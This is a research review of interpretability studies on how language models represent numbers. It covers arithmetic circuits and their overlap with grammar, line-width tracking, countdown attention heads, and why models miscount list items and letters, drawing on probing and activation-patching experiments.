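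All five models turned number words into digits with 100% accuracy, although their accuracy on sums in words ranged from 41% to 85%. The scoring counted only the first token, so the rewriting task mainly tested whether the models could read the first number. Still, the result suggests that rewriting the sum in digits before solving it would be an easy fix for a model that can write out its working.

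### Whether arithmetic borrows from grammar

Language models learn mostly from ordinary prose, so their arithmetic might rely on circuits that formed for grammar. In 6 + 2 * 5, the 2 and the 5 belong together, as "many" and "students" do in "many students study", so a circuit that groups words could in principle also group numbers.

Kisako and colleagues tested this idea with two matched tasks: identifying which part of an expression to calculate first, and identifying the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Llama, the sentence circuit scored 0.12 on expressions, compared with 0.51 for the expression circuit. The expression circuit scored 0.26 on sentences, compared with 0.75 for the sentence circuit.

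This is evidence against a shared grouping circuit, but it isn't conclusive. Naming the main word of a phrase is grammatical analysis, and a model may use different parts for that than for understanding a sentence. The circuit for sums also did poorly at choosing what to calculate first, scoring 0.43, hardly more than the 0.40 of the circuit for verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may combine several terms at once instead of parsing an expression step by step.

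In the table above, the circuits for sums contribute almost nothing to pronouns or categories, but the three language circuits score between 0.17 and 0.34 on sums in digits, which is 29 to 59% of the score of the circuit for sums. This asymmetry is similar in Qwen3-8B and weaker in Gemma-2-2B.

General-purpose parts could explain some of this. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared the circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with those for five tasks that use language for something else, such as tracking objects or comparing years. They found that every MLP block belonged to every circuit. Most of the connections common to all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another, at every depth of the model. When the researchers left these connections out, the circuits shrank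 by at least half.

The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form, and 0.11 both between two of the other tasks and between a task about form and one of the others. In Llama-3, the circuits for plain sums and for repeating a random token had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the tasks about form. On these figures, arithmetic looks separate from grammar, but most tasks, including different grammar tasks, look almost as separate from one another.

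### Why low overlap does not prove independence

An overlap of 0.15 should be compared with perhaps 0.4, not with 1, because even circuits for nearly identical tasks overlap only partly. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found an overlap of 0.43 between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched repeatedly for a copying circuit, and in their largest model the results agreed no better. When they used two different search methods, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.60.

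The method that both Kisako's and Hanna's teams used is sensitive to the choice of examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different wordings of the same task activate distinct circuits, and it cites earlier work in which the method found significantly different circuits on new samples of the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits are also less stable in larger models. Some of the difference between the circuits for "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" could come from these effects, even if the model adds the numbers the same way in both cases.

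Differences in circuit size lower the overlap score further. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections and the circuit for naming an object's colour contained 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap score would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24.

For these reasons, testing one task's circuit on another task is more informative. When Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle did this, the tasks about form separated more clearly from the others. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between the other tasks, but 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. Even within a group, though, most circuits worked poorly on each other's tasks.

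The best evidence that arithmetic doesn't depend on grammar circuits comes from switching off neurons in larger models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering arithmetic, language, logic, code, and physical and social situations. The nine arithmetic tasks included sums written in symbols and in words, and the models used the same neurons for both.

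For each task, the researchers took the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most and replaced their activity with activity from a version of the problem with a different answer. Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points, but on tasks outside language by less than 0.5. Disrupting the neurons for one task in arithmetic, logic or code lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other tasks in that group and by 3.0 points on tasks outside it. The small effects across groups suggest that these models don't do sums with the neurons they use for grammar.

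Han and colleagues chose the neurons by their importance at the last position in the prompt, when the model has already read the sum and is about to answer. They found that language neurons, unlike the others, were common in early layers, and suggest that these neurons interpret the text before other parts of the model solve the problem. The model may therefore need language circuits to identify the numbers in a sum written in words, even if it adds them with neurons that have little to do with grammar.

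## Keeping track of how much of a line or sentence is left

Unlike sums, some tasks depend on numbers that aren't in the prompt. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. The text doesn't state the width, and tokens don't come with a count of their letters, but models can still do this well. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. Two of them later helped find a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which seems to use it for sentences, random strings and tables.

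### One word too long for the line

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The main example has a line width of 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters so far, and the next word should be "aluminum". If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin".

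| Next word | Characters, with the space before it | Length of the line | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| aluminum | 9 | 51 | line break |
| tin | 4 | 46 | "tin" |

The model therefore needs the number of characters so far (42), the line width (50), the room left (8) and the length of the next word (9 with its space). It can only estimate the width. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and adding the word after it, "the", would have made 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. The next word would bring the current line to 51 characters, and even a perfect counter couldn't be sure that was too long. Claude gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

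### Counting characters along a curve

By the end of its second layer, Claude has a good estimate of the number of characters so far in the line. A linear probe at that point explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, not the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages.

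Ten features mark out stretches of this curve, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. At the word "called", two were active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and one for 45 to 65.

A curve that bends through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without placing any of them very far out, much as circles do for the numbers in a sum. On a straight line, the model would have to place 150 very far out or put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

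The model mostly uses five attention heads in the first layer to estimate how many characters are in the line so far, instead of counting letter by letter. One of these heads attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the break, its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its output indicates about 40, which is roughly eight tokens of five characters each. The head then adjusts this figure for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads do the same over different distances, and heads in the second layer refine the result.

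Two interventions show that the model uses this count. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the dimensions that carry it, Claude became much worse at predicting line breaks, while its predictions of other tokens hardly changed. Switching off randomly chosen dimensions didn't have this effect. They also replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Replacing only the contents of the six dimensions was enough to change this.

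### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the line width at earlier line breaks, where separate features represent the length of the line that just ended. Attention heads compare this length with the current count.

An attention head compares a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called the key, and attends most where the two match best. In Claude, some heads rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This works for any width because the rotation shifts the whole curve.

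A single boundary head can't measure how much room is left. The first one Gurnee and colleagues examined produced similar output with 5 characters left and with 17. Claude has sets of about three such heads, each most sensitive at different distances from the edge, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. In the aluminum example, the researchers also replaced the activity for the actual room left with activity for other amounts, which changed the probability of a line break.

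Later in the model, the representations of the room left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost independent directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the combinations that fit from those that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, such a boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't. In the aluminum example, the model had a likely next word before it settled on a break. A feature for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching edge both activated a third feature, which raised the score of a line break and lowered that of "aluminum".

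The evidence for this last comparison is weaker than for the earlier steps, since it comes from tracing features and from how well the boundary fits. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how the model allows for long words that take several tokens.

### Two characters that disrupt the count

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" separate a heading from the code that follows. A model may need to start counting there instead of at the line break, and some of the heads did attend to "@@".

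The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer favoured a line break. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model's answers when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

Of the 180 pairs of characters tested, most reduced the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, mainly pairs common in code such as ">>" and "}}", reduced the probability much more. Many of the most disruptive pairs also drew the counting heads' attention away from the line breaks.

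This is useful evidence of reuse because the researchers found the misleading input by studying what else the heads do. We would not expect a mechanism that only counted characters in prose to respond to "@@".

### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of this work on 1,000 web documents, all wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged.

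| Models | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12–20% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and up | 61–68% |
| Gemma-3 | 64–75% |
| Gemma-2 | 71–78% |

GPT-2 XL is more than three times the size of Pythia-410m but did far worse. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in a model's training data matters more than its size, though it didn't test this by training models on different data.

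The open models also seem to represent the count in different layers. Linear probes worked best between layers 3 and 18, depending on the model. Three dimensions accounted for at least 94% of the variation between counts in every model except GPT-2.

Some of this difference may come from testing only one line width. If every line is 150 characters wide, the room left is always 150 minus the count, so a probe's result can't show which of the two the model represents. Claude works out the room left after the count, and the later layers in the open models might partly reflect the same step. Repeating the test with several widths would settle this.

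A model can have a readable count and still break lines badly. In Pythia-160m, the best probe explained 74% of the variation in position, but the model placed only 36% of its breaks correctly. In Gemma-3-4B, the best probe explained only 49%, yet every Gemma-3 model placed at least 64% of its breaks correctly. T-Tech used probes but didn't intervene on any of the models, so it is unknown whether these models use the count as Claude does.

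Experiments on shortening sentences, a related task, give some causal evidence from open models. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. The number of tokens written so far was easiest to recover from the output of the second layer's attention heads. Multiplying a few values in that output by negative numbers made the summaries longer. Positive multipliers made them shorter, but only when the prompt gave detailed information about length. *LARFT* (2026) reports that probes could recover the length of the text so far from layer 2 onwards, but could recover the length the model was going to write only from much deeper layers. This resembles the order in Claude, which tracks position first and compares it with a goal later.

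### Three heads that count down

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) first gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a task with an explicit goal, such as writing a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope".

To find where the model stores the target word count, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the number of words requested. For example, one prompt might ask for ten words and the other for six, with both answers beginning with the same five words and the six-word answer ending in "telescope". The researchers stopped the ten-word answer after its fifth word and, at the token "-word" in the instruction, replaced the model's activity with activity from the six-word prompt. If that activity carries the target, "telescope" should become more likely as the next word. It did when they patched any layer from about 4 to 18. Patching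 later layers had almost no effect, so the model must have already retrieved the target from that token.

In layer 18, only three heads took a noticeable amount of information from "-word". One had its largest output early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third was strongest just before the end. Their combined output rose smoothly as the sentence approached its target length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

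They identified these heads by the size of their output and didn't switch them off. The patching strengthens the case, because something in layer 18 must read the target and no other head in that layer takes much from that token. But it's unclear how badly the model would do without the three heads, or whether other heads would take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's name circuit.

### Lengths that the prompt only implies

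A model can also infer a length from examples. If a text quotes two random strings of 40 characters, a third will probably have 40 too. Dunefsky and colleagues generated prompts like this and tested whether the model stores the length at the mark that closes each string.

Researchers gave the model two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the beginning of a third. At the closing marks of the first two, they replaced the model's activity with activity from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Its predictions were nearly as close to that length as when it was given the shorter strings. The activity at the closing marks therefore carries the length that the model uses to predict where the next string ends.

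This experiment replaced all the activity at those marks, so it doesn't show which heads read it. The link to the countdown heads comes from comparing their keys and queries. All three heads use the same keys, which Dunefsky and colleagues collected from random strings, DNA sequences and instructions to write a sentence. Each length in one kind of prompt had a clear best match in the others, and the matching lengths rose almost in proportion. They weren't equal because the tasks use different units of length, such as words and characters.

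The keys lie along a curve, and the queries, which represent the current position, lie along a similar one. In two of the heads, key and query match best when the position equals the target length, while the third head responds earlier. Claude has much the same arrangement, including the ripples in each curve.

These similarities suggest that the heads compare a position with a goal in the same way in all three tasks. A more direct test would copy the target from a sentence instruction to the closing mark of a random string, then predict where the next string should end, using the results on matching lengths to convert words to characters. Feucht and colleagues copied totals between sums and months in this way, but Dunefsky and colleagues patched only within each task.

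The resemblance between Llama and Claude doesn't show that either model reuses a circuit. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer only to predict line breaks at one width. It formed a curve for the character count just as its predictions became accurate. Switching off the dimensions that carried the count had no effect early in training, but did more harm as the curve formed. A dedicated mechanism can develop this kind of curve too, probably because the curve is an efficient way to store a count.

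### Tweets, hashes and haikus

To look for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the sentence task. They averaged the output of layer 18's attention heads at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, such as two words, and subtracted the average at all other positions. They ran these probes on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chatbot conversations. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, described the passages where the probes responded strongly, and the researchers selected those they found interesting.

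| Text | What sets the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| DNA sequences | Earlier sequences of the same length |
| SHA-256 hashes (codes that identify a file or message) | Always 64 characters |
| Haikus | Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |
| Cells in plain-text tables | The width of the cells above |
| Lists of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the answer |
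| Rounded numbers | The number of decimal places |

The probes responded near the ends of the tweets, DNA sequences, hashes and table cells. On the haiku, however, the probe responded to most of the poem, most strongly at the break after the second line, but its response was negative at the break after the first.

The variety is striking, particularly as some articles don't clearly mark where a tweet begins. But these are hand-picked examples, and nobody has tested whether the model needs the countdown heads to end a tweet or a table cell. Dunefsky and colleagues also don't report how many of the strong responses had nothing to do with a fixed length. The wording of a tweet can suggest that it is about to end, and a probe for the last words of a sentence might respond to that wording without any counting. The DNA example from the search did lead to one proper test, the experiments on random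 strings.

### One general routine or several

On this evidence, a model writing a ten-word sentence probably reuses a routine it learned for something else, because the same heads appear to handle lengths that have nothing to do with sentences. The original task is harder to identify. Training text contains many tables, hashes and wrapped lines, and counting down helps a model predict where any text of predictable length will end. The heads may have formed for all of these at once, in which case they are better described as a general mechanism than as a circuit for one task.

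Instructions to write a sentence of a given length are probably much rarer in ordinary text than in the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The countdown heads may therefore have formed before the model learned the sentence task. Researchers could check this fairly easily by looking for the same heads in the version of Llama-3.1-70B that Meta released without the later training.

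Models may also represent remaining length in more than one way. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in the answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some answers counted up or down to a number, and others solved problems or answered questions. Probes trained on the problems and questions beat a constant guess on the counting answers in 10 of 18 tests, but probes trained on counting failed on the other answers in all 22 tests. The counting probes may have relied on the numbers in the text, so their failure isn't strong evidence against a shared signal, but it does show that a probe for remaining length can fail on tasks it wasn't trained on.

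Merzouk and colleagues also changed the length of answers to school maths problems. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activity along the direction that a probe had found reduced the average from 227 tokens to as few as 155, or raised it to as many as 283. They didn't compare this with moving it in random directions, and they point out that the model may not normally use the signal.

### Why the count is only approximate

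Nearly all of Llama's sentences had exactly the right length when the target was 10 words or fewer. The errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was below 4 words for a target of 24 words.

Errors should grow with the count when a model counts along a curve like Claude's. Claude's features cover wider ranges at higher counts, so the activity for 100 and 105 characters should be harder to tell apart than the activity for 10 and 15. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to predict the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters. An error of that size often does no harm in wrapped text, because many words either fit easily or are clearly too long. In the example, "tin" leaves 4 characters to spare, so the model could overestimate the character count by 3 and still be right. "Aluminum" is harder because it is only one character too long. But when the model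 is asked how many items a list contains, any error makes the answer wrong.

Grammar may cause some of Llama's errors, since a sentence that has to end in "telescope" may need a word more or less than planned. But the model's predictions of the length of random strings, which have no grammar, were also only approximately right, so imprecise counting probably accounts for at least part of the error. Hashes would be a better test of precision because a SHA-256 hash must have exactly 64 characters, but Dunefsky and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the model ends one.

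## Counting list items and letters, and why the answer is often wrong

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to count the items in short lists. The model was right on every list of ten common English words, but on only 5% of lists of eleven.

When a model miscounts a short list like these, researchers can usually still recover the right count from inside it. For much longer lists, they have found no part of the model that contains the exact count. Models can often avoid both problems by writing out the count as they go, if they can keep track of which items they have already counted.

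### Hidden letters and blurred attention

One common explanation for miscounting is tokenization. A model reads "strawberry" as one or a few tokens, so it doesn't receive the separate letters it has to count. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists tokenization as one cause, along with the way models represent position and the content of their training data. Another common explanation is that an attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide, so each item gets a smaller share as a list grows, and the model may miss some.

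In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether tokens hide letters from language models. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters) how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. But in most layers, linear probes could recover the count more than 80% of the time from the models' activations at the word's last token. The probes were tested on words that weren't in their training data, so they couldn't have relied on memorised answers. Models evidently learn how tokens are spelled, even though their input doesn't show the individual letters.

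Ait Hou and colleagues tested the explanations on lists. They gave seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked only for the number of items. Some lists contained common words, and others contained random strings of consonants and digits, which take about four times as many tokens per item. Every model did better on the random strings, which should have been harder if extra tokens caused the errors.

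| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical error on common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | Too high |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few numbers, such as 8, 9 or 11 |

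Random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, which may have made them easier to count. The result therefore rules out only the simple claim that more tokens make counting harder.

Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy was 77 percentage points higher on lists of 10, 12 and 14 common words than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Blurred attention doesn't seem to explain these errors either, because it should make accuracy fall steadily as lists grow. The version of the model without instruction training already had a gap of 47 points, so the later training strengthened an existing preference. The cause of that preference is unknown. Ait Hou and colleagues searched some of OLMo's training data for the source of that model's favourite numbers and didn't find it.

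Related models don't always make the same errors. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller version of Gemma 2 27B, gave the same middling number for most of the longer lists, so it was sometimes right by chance.

### The right count behind the wrong answer

Ait Hou and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activity at the position where each model was about to answer. On lists that the model got wrong, the probes recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. Probes trained to recover the model's answer were right only 40 to 76% of the time on the same lists, so the true count was easier to read from the activity than the answer the model gave.

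This resembles the readout failure in which Llama had the correct sum but named the wrong month. The evidence there was stronger because the model itself gave the correct total when researchers moved the activity into a written sum, whereas here only the probe gave the correct count.

The probes also failed on lists longer than those they were trained on. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items, its average estimate for every length from 11 to 15 was about 10. When they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of the training data, the probe was right on that length more than 70% of the time, so it could fill a gap between counts it had seen.

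### A repair that breaks more answers than it fixes

If a late part of the model replaces the right count with a number the model tends to output, weakening that part should correct some wrong answers. Ait Hou and colleagues identified late MLP blocks that pushed Qwen towards its wrong answers, then multiplied a block's output by −0.5, reversing and halving its effect. Among odd-length lists that the models had miscounted, this corrected 20% of answers in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B. The same procedure corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, although that model also tends to replace odd numbers with even ones.

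Even in Qwen, the edit fixed 84 answers and broke 182. Other multipliers also helped some lists and hurt others. Varying the multiplier raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. We would expect this if the block shifts the model's preference between neighbouring numbers. If the block only interfered with a correct count, weakening it should help with both kinds of list.

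A different edit shifted the residual stream using average activity for particular groups of lists. It corrected up to 28% of these errors in Gemma, but accuracy fell from 100% to 35% on a set of lists that Gemma had previously got right. The researchers also tried to predict from a model's errors whether the first edit would work. They expected it to do almost nothing in Mistral Small, which they had held back for this test, but it corrected 28% of the errors.

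### Where the count might be lost

Three other studies from 2026 propose specific faults. Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the right answer. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its activity at earlier layers to see which token would be most likely at that point. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1 to questions about letters, and its final layer raised the probability of this default answer by about 30%. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers were close to random, the increase was about 7%.

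A rise like this doesn't necessarily mean that the model was about to give the right answer. The final layer may supply a default answer because the count has not reached it in a usable form. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt than at the end of the word, and Datta and colleagues found no particular attention head that carries the count between the two positions. They did find one head in the last layer that worked against the right answer, but they didn't try to repair the models.

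Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" occurs in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly but Llama-3.2-1B still didn't, although it could count ten 1s or ten 0s. Venkatesh concludes that a list of repeated words triggers a late MLP block, which overwrites the correct count with a fixed number.

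The smaller Llama model has a block that writes a fixed number. For nearly every list tested from 8 to 15 words, the logit lens gave 12 just before the block and 8 just after it. If the block were overwriting a correct count, switching it off should reveal that count. But when Venkatesh did this, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In the larger model, he replaced a similar block's output with its average on lists of ten different words. The answers for 10, 11 and 12 apples changed from 14 to 11, 11 and 13, which are closer but correct only for 11 apples.

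In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) argues that models represent the count in a form that their output step can't use. To score a token, a model compares its final vector with an output vector for that token. In the three models Garcia studied, the direction in which activity changed with the count was almost at right angles to the output vectors for digits, so moving the activity from 4 to 5 along that direction would hardly change the score of any digit. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues report the same misalignment in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, and they found that a small correction to the output step improved single-digit counting by up to 80% across six models.

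Garcia's repairs suggest that the output vectors are only part of the problem. He retrained the vectors for nine digits in Qwen3-8B, which raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Lightly training the attention layers instead raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to 83.1%. After that training, the count direction in an early layer was still almost at right angles to the digit vectors, as random directions would be in such a large space. An early misalignment therefore doesn't prevent a right answer if later layers can translate the count into a digit.

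Like Ait Hou and colleagues, all three find that a count can be recovered from the model even when its answer is wrong, and they place at least part of the fault late in the model. They may be describing different faults, since they used different tasks and models. Even within one task, an edit that helped Qwen did little for Gemma. Garcia's success with the attention layers and the weaker results of Datta's probes at the end of the prompt also suggest that part of the fault arises earlier, when the model moves the count to the position where it has to answer.

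### What a probe cannot show

A probe can succeed by finding something that changes along with the count. In Venkatesh's lists, each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the count right from length alone. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, separated count from length by mixing other items into the lists. They could recover the count and the total length independently in six open models. The models answered these counting questions correctly only 10 to 48% of the time, although the counts were well within the range they could manage on plain lists.

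A probe may also find a direction that the model doesn't use. When Dai and Fan changed the count along that direction at the end of the prompt, the answer stayed the same at almost every layer they tried, in all six models. When they copied the whole final-layer vector from another prompt, the model began its answer with the first token of the other prompt's answer, even if they restored the original value along the probe's direction. So at the end of the prompt, the models were answering from something other than the count that the probe read.

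*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* introduces a more informative tool, which copies the model's activity from one item of a list into a blank counting prompt and reads the model's answer. The answer shows that the activity at an item can include a running count of the items so far. In at least some short lists, the model can use this count.

### Lists that exceed a model's counting capacity

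The evidence for readout failure comes mainly from counts of 15 or fewer. Dai and Fan looked for the point at which a model loses count altogether. They showed 205 models strings of identical items, such as "a, a, a", without tools, and recorded whether each answer was exactly right as the strings grew. They define a model's counting capacity as the length τ that best divides this record into a reliable part and an unreliable one:

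probability of an exact answer = p₁ up to length τ, and p₂ beyond it, where p₁ > 1/2 > p₂

A single early mistake doesn't determine a model's counting capacity. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The median rose only 1.6-fold from the oldest group of models to the newest, while the amount of text the models could take in grew about 80-fold.

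Accuracy usually fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth the size of the capacity. Beyond that point, many answers were round numbers far from the true count, but others were wrong by a fixed amount. In one test, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. The model made the same error when it had to answer in words, so the mistake doesn't come from writing the digits.

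How high a model can count also depends on the list's format. One leading model counted up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did. A counter that worked on any kind of item should not be this sensitive to the separator.

In the six open models (20 to 120 billion parameters), probes recovered the exact count from early layers 69 to 96% of the time, as long as the list was within the model's capacity. Beyond that capacity, Dai and Fan found no place where they could read the count exactly. In the earliest layer tested, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count, but more slowly than it did within capacity. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose.

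Those estimates come from probes fitted to shorter lists, and Ait Hou's probes also failed beyond the lengths they were fitted to. A failed probe alone therefore can't prove that the count is gone, but an intervention gives some independent evidence that it is. Within capacity, shifting the count at every item in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of the shift. Beyond capacity, the effect was at most 0.1.

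An earlier version of the work, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, describes the same change in Gemma 3 27B. The model made its first mistake at 27 items, then repeatedly answered 60 and later 100. Near and beyond its limit, its preference for the correct number fell sharply, and sometimes reversed, even when the researchers supplied the beginning of the correct answer. These long-list errors differ from readout failures on short lists because the model may no longer have an exact count to read out.

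### Whether counting borrows a routine for tracking

Dai and Fan suggest that counting may depend on a more general ability to track something that changes at every step. To test this, they replaced a model's activity at the last 8 to 12 items of one list with its activity from another list. When the list continued, three models often counted on from the other list's total, and gave exactly the expected answer in 26 of 51 cases. They then did the same with descriptions of four objects that swap places. In Gemma 4 26B, this moved the answers towards the object locations in the other description in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% for a sham replacement.

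This is weak evidence that the two tasks share a circuit. The edit replaces all activity at those positions from an early layer onwards, so it could work even if different circuits stored their results in the same place. Dai and Fan also had two models count while doing a second task. In each model, one kind of second task reduced counting capacity, but in one model the drop was not clearly larger than the drop with irrelevant text of the same length. None of these experiments tests whether list counting uses the attention heads that track the length of a line.

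### Splitting a long list

Counting items one at a time takes successive steps, each of which depends on the previous total. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that a model processes all the items in parallel within each layer, so a single pass offers few successive steps. A model can still estimate a count without using one layer per item. Claude estimates counts of up to 150 characters within two layers, but an exact count is harder to get this way.

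Writing lets the model take more steps. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, used lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple". They divided some lists into parts with vertical bars and asked the model for a subtotal for each part before the final answer. They also tried the bars without subtotals, and undivided lists with an instruction to count step by step.

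| Model and list length | Undivided, answer only | Undivided, with steps | Divided, answer only | Divided, with subtotals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 21–30 | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of the models, neither the bars nor the written steps were enough alone. This appears to be because the running count restarts after each bar. When Hasani and colleagues copied activity from the end of each part of the list into a blank counting prompt, Qwen2.5-7B output the size of that part, not the total so far. Without subtotals, a model must therefore find and add several small counts in one pass. On divided lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama's wrong answers were exactly the size of the largest part.

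When a model counts using subtotals, attention heads copy each count from the end of its part into the written text, and the model later adds the written numbers. Hasani and colleagues confirmed the addition step by swapping activity between two answers, one with subtotals of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the other with 5, 6 and 3 (total 14). Swapping the activity for the second subtotal changed the model's totals to 21 and 12, although the written subtotals stayed the same.

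Most of the remaining errors were in the subtotals. Once those were written, the models added them correctly 86 to 100% of the time. The written-out procedure thus combines counting a few items and adding small numbers, both of which the models can already do in a single pass. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, could often do both together without writing subtotals. On divided lists of 41 to 50 items, it scored 75% when it gave only the answer and 52% when it wrote out subtotals.

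### Finding one item at a time

Written steps help in a different way when the items are scattered through a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records about cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. They compared 12 pairs of models, most of them the same model with written reasoning on or off. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Across all lengths and counts, reasoning improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

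A model that answers directly has to collect information about all the records at once. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the important attention heads spread their attention over most of the records when the model answers. With reasoning on, the model lists the records one by one, and other heads attend mainly to the next record.

Writing out a list also makes the model's running count clearer. Shan and colleagues tried to work out how many of ten records had appeared so far from Qwen's activity at each one. They were right 46% of the time using the records in the original passage, and 98% of the time using the list Qwen had written.

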